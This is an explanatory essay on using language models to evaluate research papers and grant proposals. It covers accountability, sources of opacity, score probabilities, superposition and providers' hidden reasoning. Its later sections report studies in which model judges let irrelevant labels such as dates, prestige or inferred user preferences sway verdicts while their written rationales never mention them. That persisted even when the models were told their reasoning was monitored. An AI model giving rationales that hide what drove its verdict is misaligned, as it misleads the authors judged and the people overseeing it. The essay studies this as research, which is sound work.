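# Opaque judgements by language models and accountability in the evaluation of research

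## What happens when a language model evaluates research?

Research evaluation means deciding which papers to publish and which projects to fund. Journals, conferences and funding bodies mostly do this through peer review, in which other researchers in the field give their opinions on a submission and an editor, chair or panel makes the decision. In the past few years, people have begun using language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to comment on drafts and write reviews. In at least one recent case, a model turned down grant applications that no person had read. More than half of the researchers in one recent survey reported using AI tools while reviewing (Verma, 2026, *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*). A model can produce a fluent review in minutes, but it is much harder to find out why it produced that review rather than another, and this matters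 most to the person whose work it turned down.

### The steps of review, and what the author gets

The chairs of ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, list four purposes of peer review in explaining their submission policies for 2027: picking out the findings that deserve wide attention, pushing authors to improve their work, signalling credibility to outsiders, and helping institutions allocate jobs and money. They also divide the judgement into correctness, which is mostly objective but can take a lot of work to verify, and significance, which they consider entirely subjective. An author can sometimes prove a reviewer wrong about a theorem, but an author who disagrees about significance can dispute little except the reasons the reviewer gives.

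At a journal, an editor looks at the manuscript first and may reject it without review (a "desk rejection"). Otherwise the editor finds reviewers, usually two or three, who write reports and recommend an outcome. The editor then accepts the manuscript, rejects it or asks for changes, and a revised manuscript often goes back to the same reviewers. The process is slow, and *AI and the Future of Academic Peer Review* (Porsdam Mann, Aboy and colleagues) cites typical lags of 9 to 18 months between submission and publication. The author gets a decision and, if the paper went out for review, the reports. Many journals also allow appeals, normally to the editor.

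Computer scientists publish largely through conferences, which run on a fixed calendar. AAAI, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, reviews papers for the main track of its 2027 conference in two phases. In the first, two people review each paper, and a senior committee member decides whether it advances, under the oversight of an area chair and the program chairs. Papers that advance get more reviews, their authors write a response, the reviewers discuss, and a senior member recommends a decision. Authors whose papers are rejected in the first phase see their reviews immediately but cannot respond. The reviews are advisory, and whoever combines them has more influence over the outcome. NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, tells its area chairs in *Refining the Review Cycle* that their judgement "largely determines our program".

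Conferences seldom hear appeals against their decisions. ICLR allowed one narrow kind in its 2026 round, when it rejected papers that cited nonexistent works. According to its retrospective (ICLR, 2026), at least three people checked each suspect paper, and authors could contest a mistaken flag.

In grant review, staff check that the applicant is eligible, outside experts usually write reports, some funders let the applicant reply, and a panel ranks the proposals. The funder then pays for proposals from the top of the list until its budget runs out, so a proposal can fail without having much wrong with it. Applicants get a decision and usually some feedback, which may be brief. Funders that hear appeals commonly limit them to mistakes of procedure, so an applicant who thinks the panel misjudged the science usually can't appeal on that ground.

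### Why institutions are turning to models

Evaluating research requires experts with time to spare, and most of them are unpaid for this work. They were getting harder to find well before chatbots arrived. Porsdam Mann and colleagues cite a study of five Elsevier journals in which the share of review invitations that researchers accepted fell from 43.6% in 2010 to 30.9% in 2017.

Submissions to machine learning conferences have risen steeply. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) gives 9,467 submissions for 2020 and 21,575 for 2025. AAAI's 2026 conference drew nearly 29,000, about double the year before, and Verma notes that its program committee had to triple, to 28,000 people. Smaller meetings are growing too, though more slowly. FAccT (2026), a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, reported a record 985 full papers,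 up 21.3%.

ICLR's figures show how this affects the supply of reviewers. For 2026, the conference received 19,525 valid submissions and collected 76,139 reviews from 18,054 reviewers, roughly four per paper and four per reviewer. About a fifth of the submissions had no author on the reviewing committee. The chairs responded by limiting each author to 20 papers for 2027, and each group in which nobody qualifies to review to one paper. Even so, Hiemstra (2026) gave an unofficial total of 60,000 submissions for 2027 in a social media post in October 2026. If that figure is right, the conference would need roughly 55,000 reviewers to keep the previous year's ratio of reviewers to submissions.

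These numbers can't be assumed to hold in every field. In economics, Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026) estimated in *AI in journals, conferences, and submissions* that between 25% and 50% of working papers showed signs of AI writing by the summer of 2026. He also found that growth was uneven across outlets and that the submission data were less dramatic than the working-paper counts.

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national funder, describes very high application volumes and low success rates in some of its schemes. Salmon (2026), in *the challenges of grant assessment reform*, attributes this partly to AI tools that make applications easier to write and partly to tighter budgets. UKRI has also committed to cutting its processing times sharply by 2031. Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions* (2026) reported in July that UKRI hopes to get faster decisions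 from panels through AI, demand management and changes to peer review.

### How a model comes to judge a paper

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and predicts what text comes next. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the number of parameters as hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions. Developers set these parameters by training the model on large amounts of text. They then usually train it further on human preferences. Annotators compare several answers to the same request, and the developers adjust the model towards the kind of answer the annotators preferred. The model writes a reply by predicting a small piece of text, adding it to the text so far, and repeating the process.

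A *model judge* is a language model given the task of scoring, ranking or reviewing a piece of work. Somebody writes instructions for it, which typically contain the venue's guidelines for reviewers and its scoring form, and adds the paper after them. The model then generates text made up of a *verdict*, which is the score, ranking or recommendation, and a *rationale*, which is the text that justifies the verdict, including any step-by-step reasoning that the user can see. The model generates the score in the same way as the sentences around it, even though the score looks like a measurement.

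In Verma's exploratory study, for example, the researchers gave six OpenAI models 137 anonymised manuscripts from the 2017 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, one at a time, with instructions from the association's reviewer guidelines. Each model wrote three independent reviews of each manuscript, with scores from 1 to 5 on nine criteria such as originality and overall recommendation. The researchers repeated this at several settings, varying the amount of reasoning for some models and the randomness of the output for others.

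Four of the six models accepted nearly every paper, and the other two, o3 and GPT-5, accepted about two-thirds. The conference had accepted fewer than a quarter. These are older models, and the instructions didn't set a target acceptance rate or ask the models to be strict, so the result is weak evidence about what a carefully built system would do today. It does show that the meaning of a verdict depends heavily on how the model behaves with other papers. A recommendation to accept carries little information when the same model, under the same instructions, recommends accepting almost everything. Someone at the venue chose the model, the wording and the settings, and the author normally sees none of those choices.

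### Four uses, by how much rests on the model

How much a bad output can hurt an author depends on where in the process the venue puts the model.

The stakes are lowest when only a paper's authors see the model's feedback. In September 2026, ICLR offered authors a week's access to Google's Paper Assistant Tool. In *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters*, Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues (2026) promised that the tool's comments would stay private and play no part in review. They warned that it may flag correct statements as errors, but an author who notices such a mistake can ignore the comment.

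A model can also help a reviewer. In an ICLR experiment that Thakkar and colleagues reported in 2025, a model commented on randomly chosen reviews. According to Porsdam Mann and colleagues, blinded raters judged the reviews better after the reviewers had revised them in response. With this kind of help, a person still reads the paper and chooses the score. But a reviewer could instead give the whole paper to a chatbot and submit its output, in which case the model has judged the paper under a human name. In 2026, ICLR was worried enough about this to run two detectors on every review and tell area chairs which reviews both had flagged as entirely machine-written.

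Some conferences add a separately labelled AI review to the human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Wagstaff and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in which AAAI provided one AI review for each of 22,977 papers for its 2026 conference. AAAI is continuing the practice for 2027 with restrictions. The AI reviews contain no ratings or recommendations, human reviewers see them only after submitting their own, and people make every decision. Such a review gives reasons without a verdict, but a list of faults can still sway an undecided committee member. Authors can respond to the AI review if their paper reaches the response stage. They can also do so at AISTATS, where the 2027 *Call for Papers* schedules the release of an AI review alongside the human ones at the start of the rebuttal period.

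A model has the most influence in triage, the first sorting that decides which submissions go on to full review. If no person checks the rejections, the model's verdict is the decision. In September 2026, Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that a UKRI-funded network called CRANE had used AI to reject half the applications to a cybersecurity call before anyone read them. Applicants rejected this way have no human review to compare with the model's.

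### Opacity, accountability and two senses of "reason"

A system is *opaque* when the people who use it or are affected by its results cannot find out why it gave a particular output. Opacity is a matter of degree and varies from person to person. A conference chair who can see the model's instructions and settings knows more than a paper's author does, but may still not know why one paper got a 3 and another a 4.

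*Accountability* is a vaguer word in ordinary use, often little more than a compliment. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, gave it a narrower meaning that is easier to test for. He defines it as a relation between an actor and a forum, which can be a court, a parliament, a professional body or a single superior. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct. Usually, the forum then asks questions and passes judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens considers the possibility of consequences essential, even if none follow in a given case, because without it the actor is merely providing information.

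Peer review already contains relations of this kind. An ICLR reviewer is an actor, and the area chair is a forum who can flag a poor review. Reviewers who are flagged repeatedly lose their place in the reviewer pool. A rejected author can ask the reviewer questions in a rebuttal but can rarely impose consequences.

Bovens's definition also separates accountability from transparency. Publishing information helps a forum do its work but does not create one. A funder could therefore publish every machine-written review it holds and remain unaccountable, if nobody had the standing to question the funder and impose consequences based on its answers.

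Opacity causes problems at the start of this sequence, where the actor has to explain and justify a verdict. These are different tasks, but the word "reason" is used for both. A reason can be a consideration that justifies the verdict, such as a sample too small to support the paper's conclusion. It can also be the factor that caused the verdict, whether or not it justifies it. When an editor says a paper was rejected because the sample is too small, readers assume that the small sample both justified and caused the rejection, and they are right if the evaluation worked as it should.

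The two can come apart. Suppose a model judge scores a proposal for a flood-forecasting project and returns this (invented) review:

> The applicants will test their method on a single river basin, and the fieldwork budget looks thin. Score: 2 out of 6. Do not fund.

Both criticisms are true. Suppose that someone at the funder replaces the name of the applicant's small college with that of a famous university, changes nothing else, and runs each version through the model twenty times to allow for randomness. The original version averages 2 and the altered one averages 5, with comments that describe the single basin as a sensible scope for a first study. The single basin is in both versions, so it cannot account for the gap between the scores. The gap comes from the applicant's institution, which is a *cue*, a feature of the input that should not affect the verdict.

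The single basin is still a fair objection, and it may also have lowered the score. Perhaps a proposal with three basins would have scored 5 from either address. But the applicants can't tell from the review that their address mattered. They might spend a year arranging access to a second river, apply again, and fail again. A panel member who checked the review against the proposal would miss the problem too, because every sentence in the review is accurate.

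## Why can the reasons not be read off the model?

Anyone who has a language model's parameters, or *weights*, can run the model and record every number it computes while producing a score. For the flood-forecasting proposal described above, those numbers would reflect whatever effect the small college's name had. But the applicants couldn't find that effect by reading the numbers, and neither could an expert without much more work. The difficulty comes partly from how the models compute, and partly from how companies sell them and how venues set them up.

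### How a paper becomes a score

Suppose a model judge must give a paper an overall score from 1 to 10. Software first cuts the instructions and the paper into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list of tens of thousands or more. The model looks up a list of numbers for each token, often thousands long, and passes these lists through a stack of *layers*. Each layer updates every token's list in two steps. One, called attention, mixes in information from earlier tokens, and the other transforms each list on its own. The list that represents a token at a given layer is called its *hidden state*. After a few layers, the hidden state at the word "basin" might contain information about the word "single" just before it and about a university's name on the first page.

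When the model has generated "Overall score:", it uses the last layer's hidden state at that point to compute a number, the *logit*, for every token that could come next. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

p(token) = e^(its logit) ÷ the sum of e^(logit) over all tokens

The results are all positive and add up to 1. The table gives invented logits for five scores, on the assumption that every other token has a negligible probability.

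| Score | Logit | Probability | Probability at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.00 | 5% | 1% |
| 5 | 3.95 | 35% | 49% |
| 6 | 3.61 | 25% | 25% |
| 7 | 3.39 | 20% | 16% |
| 8 | 3.10 | 15% | 9% |

If the venue requires a score of at least 6 for full review, the paper fails when the software always takes the most likely score, which is 5. It passes if the venue uses the average weighted by the probabilities, which is 6.05. If the software instead draws a score at random according to the probabilities, the paper passes 60% of the time. The last column shows the effect of *temperature*, a setting by which the software divides the logits before applying softmax. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 reduces the chance of passing to 50% and the average to 5.83, which is below the threshold. The hidden state behind the score is the same in all of these cases.

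The usual choice is the likeliest score, which seems to be a poor one. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested four models that judged chatbot answers and compared the likeliest score with the average of each model's score distribution. The average agreed better with human preferences in 92 of 120 comparisons. When GPT-4o scored answers one at a time from 1 to 9, the likeliest scores tied in 17% of pairs, but the averages still favoured the better answer in about 72% of those ties. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) also found that averaging several sampled scores agreed more closely with human judges than taking the likeliest output. The correlation rose from 0.635 to 0.666 in one configuration and from 0.273 to 0.346 in another. Research papers may differ from chatbot answers, but in either case a single score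 hides the close alternatives. A yes-or-no verdict hides even more, and *Auditing the Judge* (2026) describes it as a one-bit version of the underlying probabilities that discards most of the information useful for ranking.

Even the probabilities give an incomplete picture if the model writes some reasoning first. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o explain itself briefly before scoring, the standard deviation of its score probabilities fell from 0.103 to 0.039, with scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They think a model loses its initial uncertainty as it commits to one line of reasoning. A model that writes a critical review and then puts 95% on a 5 might, on another run, write a more favourable review and put 95% on a 7.

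By the last layer, the single river basin, the thin budget and the college's name have all affected many of the same entries in one list of numbers, so nothing in the calculation corresponds to a line on a review form. The logit for a score is a weighted sum of those entries. A programmer could print the sum term by term, but the terms would have labels such as "entry 2,417" rather than "applicant's institution". The information may not be lost, and researchers have partial methods for decoding hidden states, but the model does not store a list of reasons that the software could display.

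The only reasons we can read are in the text that the model generates. Comments that it writes before the score can influence the score, because they become part of the input from which the model computes it, but comments written afterwards can't have influenced it.

### Secrecy, skill and scale

In *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems*, Mann, Crook and colleagues (2023) suggest that the best way to make a system transparent depends on what makes it opaque. The best-known classification is from Jenna Burrell, a researcher on technology and society, who distinguished three kinds of opacity in her 2016 article *How the Machine "Thinks"*. The first is secrecy, as when a company conceals how its system works. The second comes from a lack of technical knowledge, since most people can't read code even when they have it. The third comes from the scale and character of machine learning itself,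 and it affects experts too.

A journal can remove the secrecy around a model judge by publishing its instructions, its settings and the rule for turning probabilities into scores. The journal may hesitate because authors could then tailor their papers to the instructions, but there is no technical obstacle.

Lack of knowledge is a different obstacle. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up about 200 gigabytes in a common format, and a historian who received that file with a rejection letter would be no better off, though an expert working on the historian's behalf might be able to use it. The problem therefore varies by field. Many authors at a machine-learning conference could make some use of logits and prompts, but most applicants to a humanities funder could not.

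To see what remains for a skilled person with full access, it helps to turn to the philosopher Kathleen Creel, who sets secrecy and lack of training aside. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, separates three things that such a person might know:

- the algorithm, meaning the high-level rules by which the system turns inputs into outputs ("functional" transparency)
- how the code carries out that algorithm ("structural" transparency)
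- what happened when the program ran on a particular occasion, with particular data and hardware ("run" transparency)

Creel argues that a person can have any of these without the others. For example, cosmologists knew which model they wanted to compute when they implemented it with two standard software packages, but they discovered coding errors only when they compared the results. A program with correct code can still go wrong in a particular run, as when cosmic rays flip bits in the memory of a telescope carried by a balloon.

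A language model involves at least two algorithms. People wrote the training algorithm, and its rules are fairly easy to describe. Training then produced another, the procedure that the trained model uses to tell a 5 from a 6, in the form of weights that nobody wrote. Creel points out that someone with a neural network's weights and input could trace every neuron's response and work out the output, at least for a smaller network. That person would still lack what Creel calls functional transparency, because they would not know why the network classified the input correctly or how much each neuron contributed.

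The philosopher Paul Humphreys suggested that a computation would become transparent if someone slowed it down enough for a person to examine each step. This is impractical for a large language model. A model that uses each of its 100 billion weights once per token performs about 100 billion multiplications per token. A person doing one multiplication a second without a break would need almost 3,200 years for a single token, and a paper has thousands. Creel also makes the practical objection, but adds a more basic one, that a person could check every step and still not understand how the steps interact to produce the result.

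Humphreys also proposed that where opacity can't be removed, scientists should stop insisting on transparency and improve their models by trial and error, treating the inside as a black box. This seems reasonable for weather forecasts, which can be checked against the actual weather. Creel replies that there is often no independent way to check a computation's result, and that looking at the process is then one way to catch mistakes. Judgements in research evaluation are hard to check because there is no answer key for significance, and when a funder rejects a proposal, nobody finds out what the project would have achieved.

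Run transparency is the kind of transparency that a venue can improve most by itself. Suppose that the software that extracts text from a PDF drops a table of sample sizes, and the judge then criticises the paper for not reporting them. Someone could find the mistake in a minute by checking a saved copy of the text that the model received, but could not find it from the weights or even a complete theory of the model.

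### Why single neurons rarely stand for single ideas

The numbers in a layer of a model are the values of individual units called *neurons*. Some neurons respond to only one kind of thing, but in large language models these seem to be rare. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes how a single neuron may respond to city names, date formats and pieces of programming code, depending on the context. An analyst who sees which neurons were active when a model chose a score may therefore not be able to tell whether the model was responding to a small sample or a famous university.

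The main explanation is *superposition*, which Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents. A network can represent more features than it has neurons if each feature corresponds to a direction, meaning a particular combination of values across several neurons, rather than to a single neuron. The researchers trained very small networks to store five features of varying importance in two dimensions. When the features were often present, a network represented only the two most important. As the features became rarer, it represented more of them, and eventually all five, in directions that pointed to the corners of a pentagon.

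*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses a simpler illustration with three colours and two dimensions. The colours can be placed at equal angles around a circle, so that red is (1, 0), green is (−0.5, 0.87) and blue is (−0.5, −0.87). The network measures how red an input is by multiplying each of its two values by the matching value for red and adding the results. Pure red gives 1. Green and blue each give −0.5, which the network can set to zero, so it can tell all three colours apart with two neurons. But an input with both red and green comes to (0.5, 0.87), which measures only 0.5 for each colour instead of 1. The scheme therefore works best when few features are present at once. This is often true of text, and any given paper involves only a tiny fraction of what a model can represent.

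Now suppose green stands for a thin budget and blue for an obscure college. An analyst who looks only at the first neuron sees −0.5 in both cases and can't tell a legitimate concern from a cue. In this example, the second neuron's value distinguishes the two. In a real model, the analyst would have to find the right directions among thousands of dimensions without already knowing which features exist. Some features also have a more complicated geometry than a single direction.

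*From Approximation to Emergence* notes that rare features are the natural candidates for superposition, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions. Researchers would therefore have to examine a particular judge to find out how cleanly it represents an applicant's institution, and they need its weights to do so. But releasing the weights would not remove any superposition, because superposition is a property of the weights.

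*Seeing without knowing*, by Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, makes this point more generally, criticising the habit of equating the ability to see a system with the ability to know how it works and govern it. The criticism applies with some force to a model stored as a file of 100 billion numbers. Disclosure can still be useful, though, because much of what hides a deployed judge's reasons has nothing to do with superposition.

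### What deployment adds

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not release the weights of their leading models. A publisher that uses one sends text to the company's servers through an API (a programming interface) and gets text back. It can't see the model's hidden states and may not get the probabilities either. *Auditing the Judge* reports that one commercial API returns probabilities for at most 20 tokens. That would usually cover a ten-point scale, but some models have offered less. Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models for its customers, listed token probabilities and temperature as unsupported for reasoning models such as o3. To build a table like the one above with one of those models, a venue would have had to run the judge many times and count the scores.

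Releasing the weights would remove this restriction, and a venue can avoid it by choosing a model whose weights are already public. Specialists could then study the model's hidden states, although superposition would still make them hard to interpret.

The model behind an API name can also change, because some names are pointers and not fixed versions. OpenAI lists gpt-5.5 next to the dated gpt-5.5-2026-04-23, and according to its guide to a later release, requests for "gpt-5.6" go to gpt-5.6-sol. A funder that records only the undated name depends on the company to tell it which model produced a verdict. If the company switched models without notice, the funder might see only a shift in the scores. That shift could be large, given how much acceptance rates differed among the OpenAI models in Verma's study.

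A funder that records the exact version of a model can identify it later, but can rerun it only if that version is still available. OpenAI announced 10 August 2026 as the shutdown date for gpt-5.2-chat-latest and gpt-5.3-chat-latest. An applicant who appealed that September against a verdict from one of these models could learn its name but could not rerun it unless OpenAI restored access. If the funder had a copy of the weights, it could rerun the model for as long as it kept them.

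With random sampling, the paper in the example above might get a 5 on Monday and a 7 on Tuesday. If the author asks why it got a 5 rather than a 7, the full answer is that the random number came out that way. Nothing about the paper accounts for the difference, so inspection can't find a reason for it. If the venue published the probabilities, or the results of twenty runs, the author could see how much luck was involved.

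A model's weights give exact probabilities for the next token after a given text. But when the model writes reasoning before its score, each token of that reasoning is drawn at random, and there are far too many possible versions to list. Even someone with full access therefore has to estimate the spread of scores by running the model repeatedly. Fixing the random numbers, or always taking the most likely token, makes a run easier to repeat but doesn't make its score better founded than nearby scores. Even then, small rounding differences between hardware configurations can change a close choice between tokens.

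Many systems also chain several model calls. The AI review system that AAAI piloted for its 2026 conference, for example, worked in several stages. A system might use one call to summarise a paper, another to check its methods, a third to search for related work, and a fourth to combine the results into a review. If the summary leaves out a control experiment, a later call may criticise the paper for lacking one, and the final review will not show where the mistake arose. This source of opacity is one of the easier ones to deal with because the intermediate results are ordinary text. An operator that saves them can trace the error to the call that introduced it, although the inner workings of each call remain opaque.

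However, the operator can save only what it receives. OpenAI offers a "pro" mode that does more model work than the standard mode and combines it into one final answer. Some of the steps then run on OpenAI's side, and the venue cannot reconstruct them from its own records.

Providers also hide most reasoning from customers. Current models usually generate a long working text before they answer, which OpenAI says can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. OpenAI withholds this text and provides a summary only on request. Google's *Gemini thinking*, which covers the Gemini 2.5 and 3 series, describes a similar arrangement, in which customers receive only the final output by default. Anthropic's *Thinking* explains that no setting returns the raw reasoning. On recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2, the reasoning field is empty unless the customer asks for a summary, which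 a different model writes. Customers pay for all of the hidden tokens. They also receive an encrypted copy, which a funder could archive with its decision but could not read.

Some of this reasoning used to be visible. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, whereas the Claude 4 models return a summary. Google's API stopped returning the reasoning of an experimental Gemini model. In the forum thread *Gemini Thinking 1-21 No Longer Returning Thoughts (API)*, developers noticed that it had disappeared whatever setting they used, and a reply confirmed the change. Anthropic says that summaries prevent misuse. OpenAI describes some of its limits on reusing hidden reasoning as a safeguard against distillation, which is training a competing model on another model's output.

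Those may be good commercial or security reasons, but the restriction is a choice. OpenAI's own gpt-oss, which has public weights, gives full access to its reasoning text, as a user points out in the forum thread *Purpose of response.reasoning_text*. If a provider released the text behind a verdict, a rejected author might learn that the model had misread a table, or had dwelt on the college's name before discussing the river basin. Or the author might find several pages about the river basin and nothing about the college. That would show that the college's name had not influenced the score only if the reasoning text reliably mentioned everything that influenced it.

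## Does the review a model writes say what moved its verdict?

A rationale is *faithful* to the degree that it reports the factors that produced the verdict. Reading it closely cannot show how faithful it is. In the invented flood-forecasting example, every sentence of the review was accurate, but the college's name also affected the score, and only swapping the name revealed this.

Researchers test whether a rationale is faithful by changing a cue while holding the content fixed. They see whether the verdict changes, then check whether the rationale mentions the cue. If the verdict changes and the rationale does not mention the cue, it has left out something that affected the verdict.

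Researchers used this method on language models before they applied it to model judges. Turpin and colleagues reported in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) that models biased towards an answer wrote step-by-step reasoning that justified the answer without mentioning the bias. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues found that models trained to reason at length often followed a hint planted in the question but rarely mentioned it.

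### Two rates and a worked example

The *verdict shift rate* is the share of verdicts that change when researchers swap a cue and keep everything else the same. The *cue acknowledgment rate* is the share of rationales that mention the cue. A high shift rate with a low acknowledgment rate is worrying, because the cue then affects the verdicts and nobody could tell from the rationales.

In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) gave GPT-4o 100 questions with two answers each and asked it to pick the better answer. The prompt also gave each answer an invented date, 2025 for one and 1950 for the other. GPT-4o chose the first answer 72 times when that answer was dated 2025 and 42 times when it was dated 1950. They report this difference of 30 percentage points as the verdict shift rate. None of GPT-4o's rationales mentioned the dates, so the acknowledgment rate was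 zero.

That difference is the number of verdicts that moved towards the newer date minus the number that moved away from it, so it can be smaller than the total number that changed. The table shows two ways 100 pairs could produce the same totals of 72 and 42.

| Choice when answer 1 has the 2025 date | Choice when answer 2 has the 2025 date | Pairs, if as few as possible changed | Pairs, if as many as possible changed |
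|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | Answer 1 | 42 | 14 |
| Answer 1 | Answer 2 | 30 | 58 |
| Answer 2 | Answer 1 | 0 | 28 |
| Answer 2 | Answer 2 | 28 | 0 |

The middle two rows are the changed verdicts, so the swap changed at least 30 verdicts and possibly as many as 86. The true number is probably nearer 30, since there is no obvious reason why a judge that favours new answers would change its verdict against many of them. But even a net shift near zero could include many changed verdicts that cancelled out. Such a result would ease concerns about discrimination against a group, but it wouldn't help an individual author whose verdict had changed.

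The acknowledgment rate is also imperfect, because it covers all the rationales, including those for verdicts that the cue did not change, and because a rationale can mention a date without giving it as a reason for the choice.

### Six judges, two datasets and six kinds of label

The same group, with additional colleagues, then ran a larger version of the test in *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), using six judges and two datasets. ELI5 consists of Reddit users' answers to requests for simple explanations, and LitBench consists of short pieces of creative writing. For each condition, the judges compared 100 pairs from each dataset at temperature 0.

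The labels were all invented and came in six families: the supposed source of the text, its date, and the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. Each label was a plain sentence after the two texts, such as "Response 1 was written by a human author." The table gives the results for three families on creative writing. The first number in each cell is the net shift, in percentage points, towards the label named first, and the number in brackets is the acknowledgment rate.

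| Judge | 2025 over 1950 | Human over language model | Educated over uneducated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 (0%) | 16 (0%) | 8 (1.5%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 (1%) | 7 (0%) | 19 (3%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 (0%) | 45 (1.5%) | 35 (6.5%) |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 (5%) | 25 (0%) | 74 (13%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 (0%) | 25 (0%) | 65 (1.5%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 (0%) | 11 (0%) | 46 (5.5%) |

Claude 3 Haiku's 71-point shift means that at least 71 of its 100 verdicts depended on which story had the 2025 date. Its rationales commented on the writing and never mentioned dates, so someone who read all of them would not have learned the main influence on the results.

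On the factual questions, two judges mentioned the date more often than the others, Gemma in 46% of its rationales and Qwen in 57%, but their verdicts still shifted by 37 and 32 points. Those mentions would at least have given a reader some warning. On creative writing, the same two models' verdicts shifted almost as much, but their rationales almost never mentioned the date. A venue that had checked whether its judge's rationales disclosed such a cue on one kind of text could therefore not have assumed that they would on another.

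The mismatch was reversed for ethnicity on the factual questions. The author's supposed ethnicity appeared in 46% of Qwen's rationales and 25% of Gemma's, but the net shift in verdicts was only 3 points for Qwen and zero for Gemma. Anyone who relied on the rationales alone would have suspected a consistent racial preference that the verdicts did not show, and would have missed the large effects of age. On creative writing, Claude 3 Haiku's verdicts shifted 29 points towards supposedly older authors and Qwen's shifted 20, but no judge's rationales mentioned age.

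Gender labels shifted verdicts by amounts ranging from about 6 points towards women to 4 towards men, and no rationale mentioned gender. With 100 pairs, differences that small could easily be chance. Labels that suggested authority had larger effects. On the factual questions, GPT-4o shifted 7 points towards a human author over an unknown source, and 18 points when the human was labelled an expert.

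Some of these labels are arguably relevant. A sensible person might prefer a 2025 explanation of a scientific topic to one from 1950, though that preference is harder to defend for short stories. The labels are also much blunter than anything in a real submission, which would not describe its author as uneducated, and neither dataset contains research papers. The average shift was larger on creative writing than on factual questions, about 23 points against 18. Labels may therefore shift verdicts about a paper's significance more than verdicts about its correctness, but that is a guess based on stories and Reddit answers.

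Newer models have superseded all six judges, so these figures can't be used as estimates for a system that a journal would set up today. But they show that a judge can give sensible-looking rationales for a hundred verdicts even when a label determines most of those verdicts.

### Does it help to write the reasons first?

The judges in that study had to give their choice before a brief reason for it, so the reason can't have influenced the choice. An obvious remedy is to ask for the reason first.

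Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested a strict version of this question on five small open models that compared summaries of documents. In most of their experiments, the two summaries were paraphrases by the same language model, with no real difference in content. The researchers labelled one as written by a language model and the other as written by older summarising software, then swapped the labels or replaced them with meaningless ones.

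The paper also found that the explanations changed even when the labels left the verdict unchanged. For Mistral 7B, about 43% of these explanations leaned towards the language of the label. The paper reports an average amount of rewriting of 0.75 to 0.81, on a scale where 0 means identical and 0.5 already means unrelated. It is hard to believe that two explanations for the same choice would differ that much, so the finding that explanations drift is more credible than the reported size of the drift.

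In the strict protocol, called Proof-Before-Preference, the judge first writes notes on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, with supporting quotations but no verdict. The software then locks the notes. The judge must score the summaries from the notes alone, and the scores determine the ranking.

One experiment showed the judges false labels and afterwards revealed the true ones. Judges that gave a direct verdict changed it in 76% to 85% of cases, even though the summaries had stayed the same. Judges with locked notes changed theirs in 5% to 22%. Only telling the judges to consider the four criteria before deciding hardly helped, as they still changed their verdicts in 76% to 82% of cases. When the researchers padded one summary with redundant text, judges with the list of criteria were more susceptible to the padding than judges without it. This is relevant to venues because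 their review forms usually provide a list of criteria.

The improvement may be smaller than it looks. With locked notes and no labels, the judges declared a tie in 82% to 94% of the equal pairs. That is the right answer for paraphrases, but a funder that must choose between two good proposals cannot use a tie. The paper also gives no confidence intervals. The judges could see the labels while writing their notes, so a label could still affect which passages a judge quotes, and locking the notes would preserve that effect.

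### Tests of newer models

The long reasoning that current models generate before they answer might be more likely to include the real grounds for a verdict. Most tests of this have used tasks other than judging research.

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 models with public weights, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.2. The models answered questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, and the input included information about the user's leanings. This information came either in the user's message or through a tool, such as one that retrieves a file. It was either a direct summary of the user's preference or raw material, such as emails and browsing history, from which the model had to infer it.

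The researchers counted how often answers followed the preference and, among those answers, how often the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer to it. This is stricter than the acknowledgment rate because a passing mention doesn't count. The share of all answers that followed the preference with no such record is

unrecorded adoption = share that followed the preference × (1 − share of those that recorded the decision)

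For example, if half of the answers follow the preference and 40% of those do not record the decision, the result is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%.

All 15 models recorded the decision less often when they had to infer the preference than when a summary stated it, and less often when it came through a tool than when it came in the user's message. The gap between the tool and the user's message ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1 32B, and telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close it. Another language model graded the reasoning. A second grader gave higher rates for every model but reproduced the main comparisons.

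The cues were about users' preferences rather than authors' prestige, so the rates don't transfer to peer review. The pattern is still concerning because a judge often learns of an author's standing indirectly, through a field site, an expensive instrument or repeated self-citations, and systems that search for related work receive text through tools. If the pattern holds for judges, their reasoning would be least informative about the cues that remain after a paper is anonymised.

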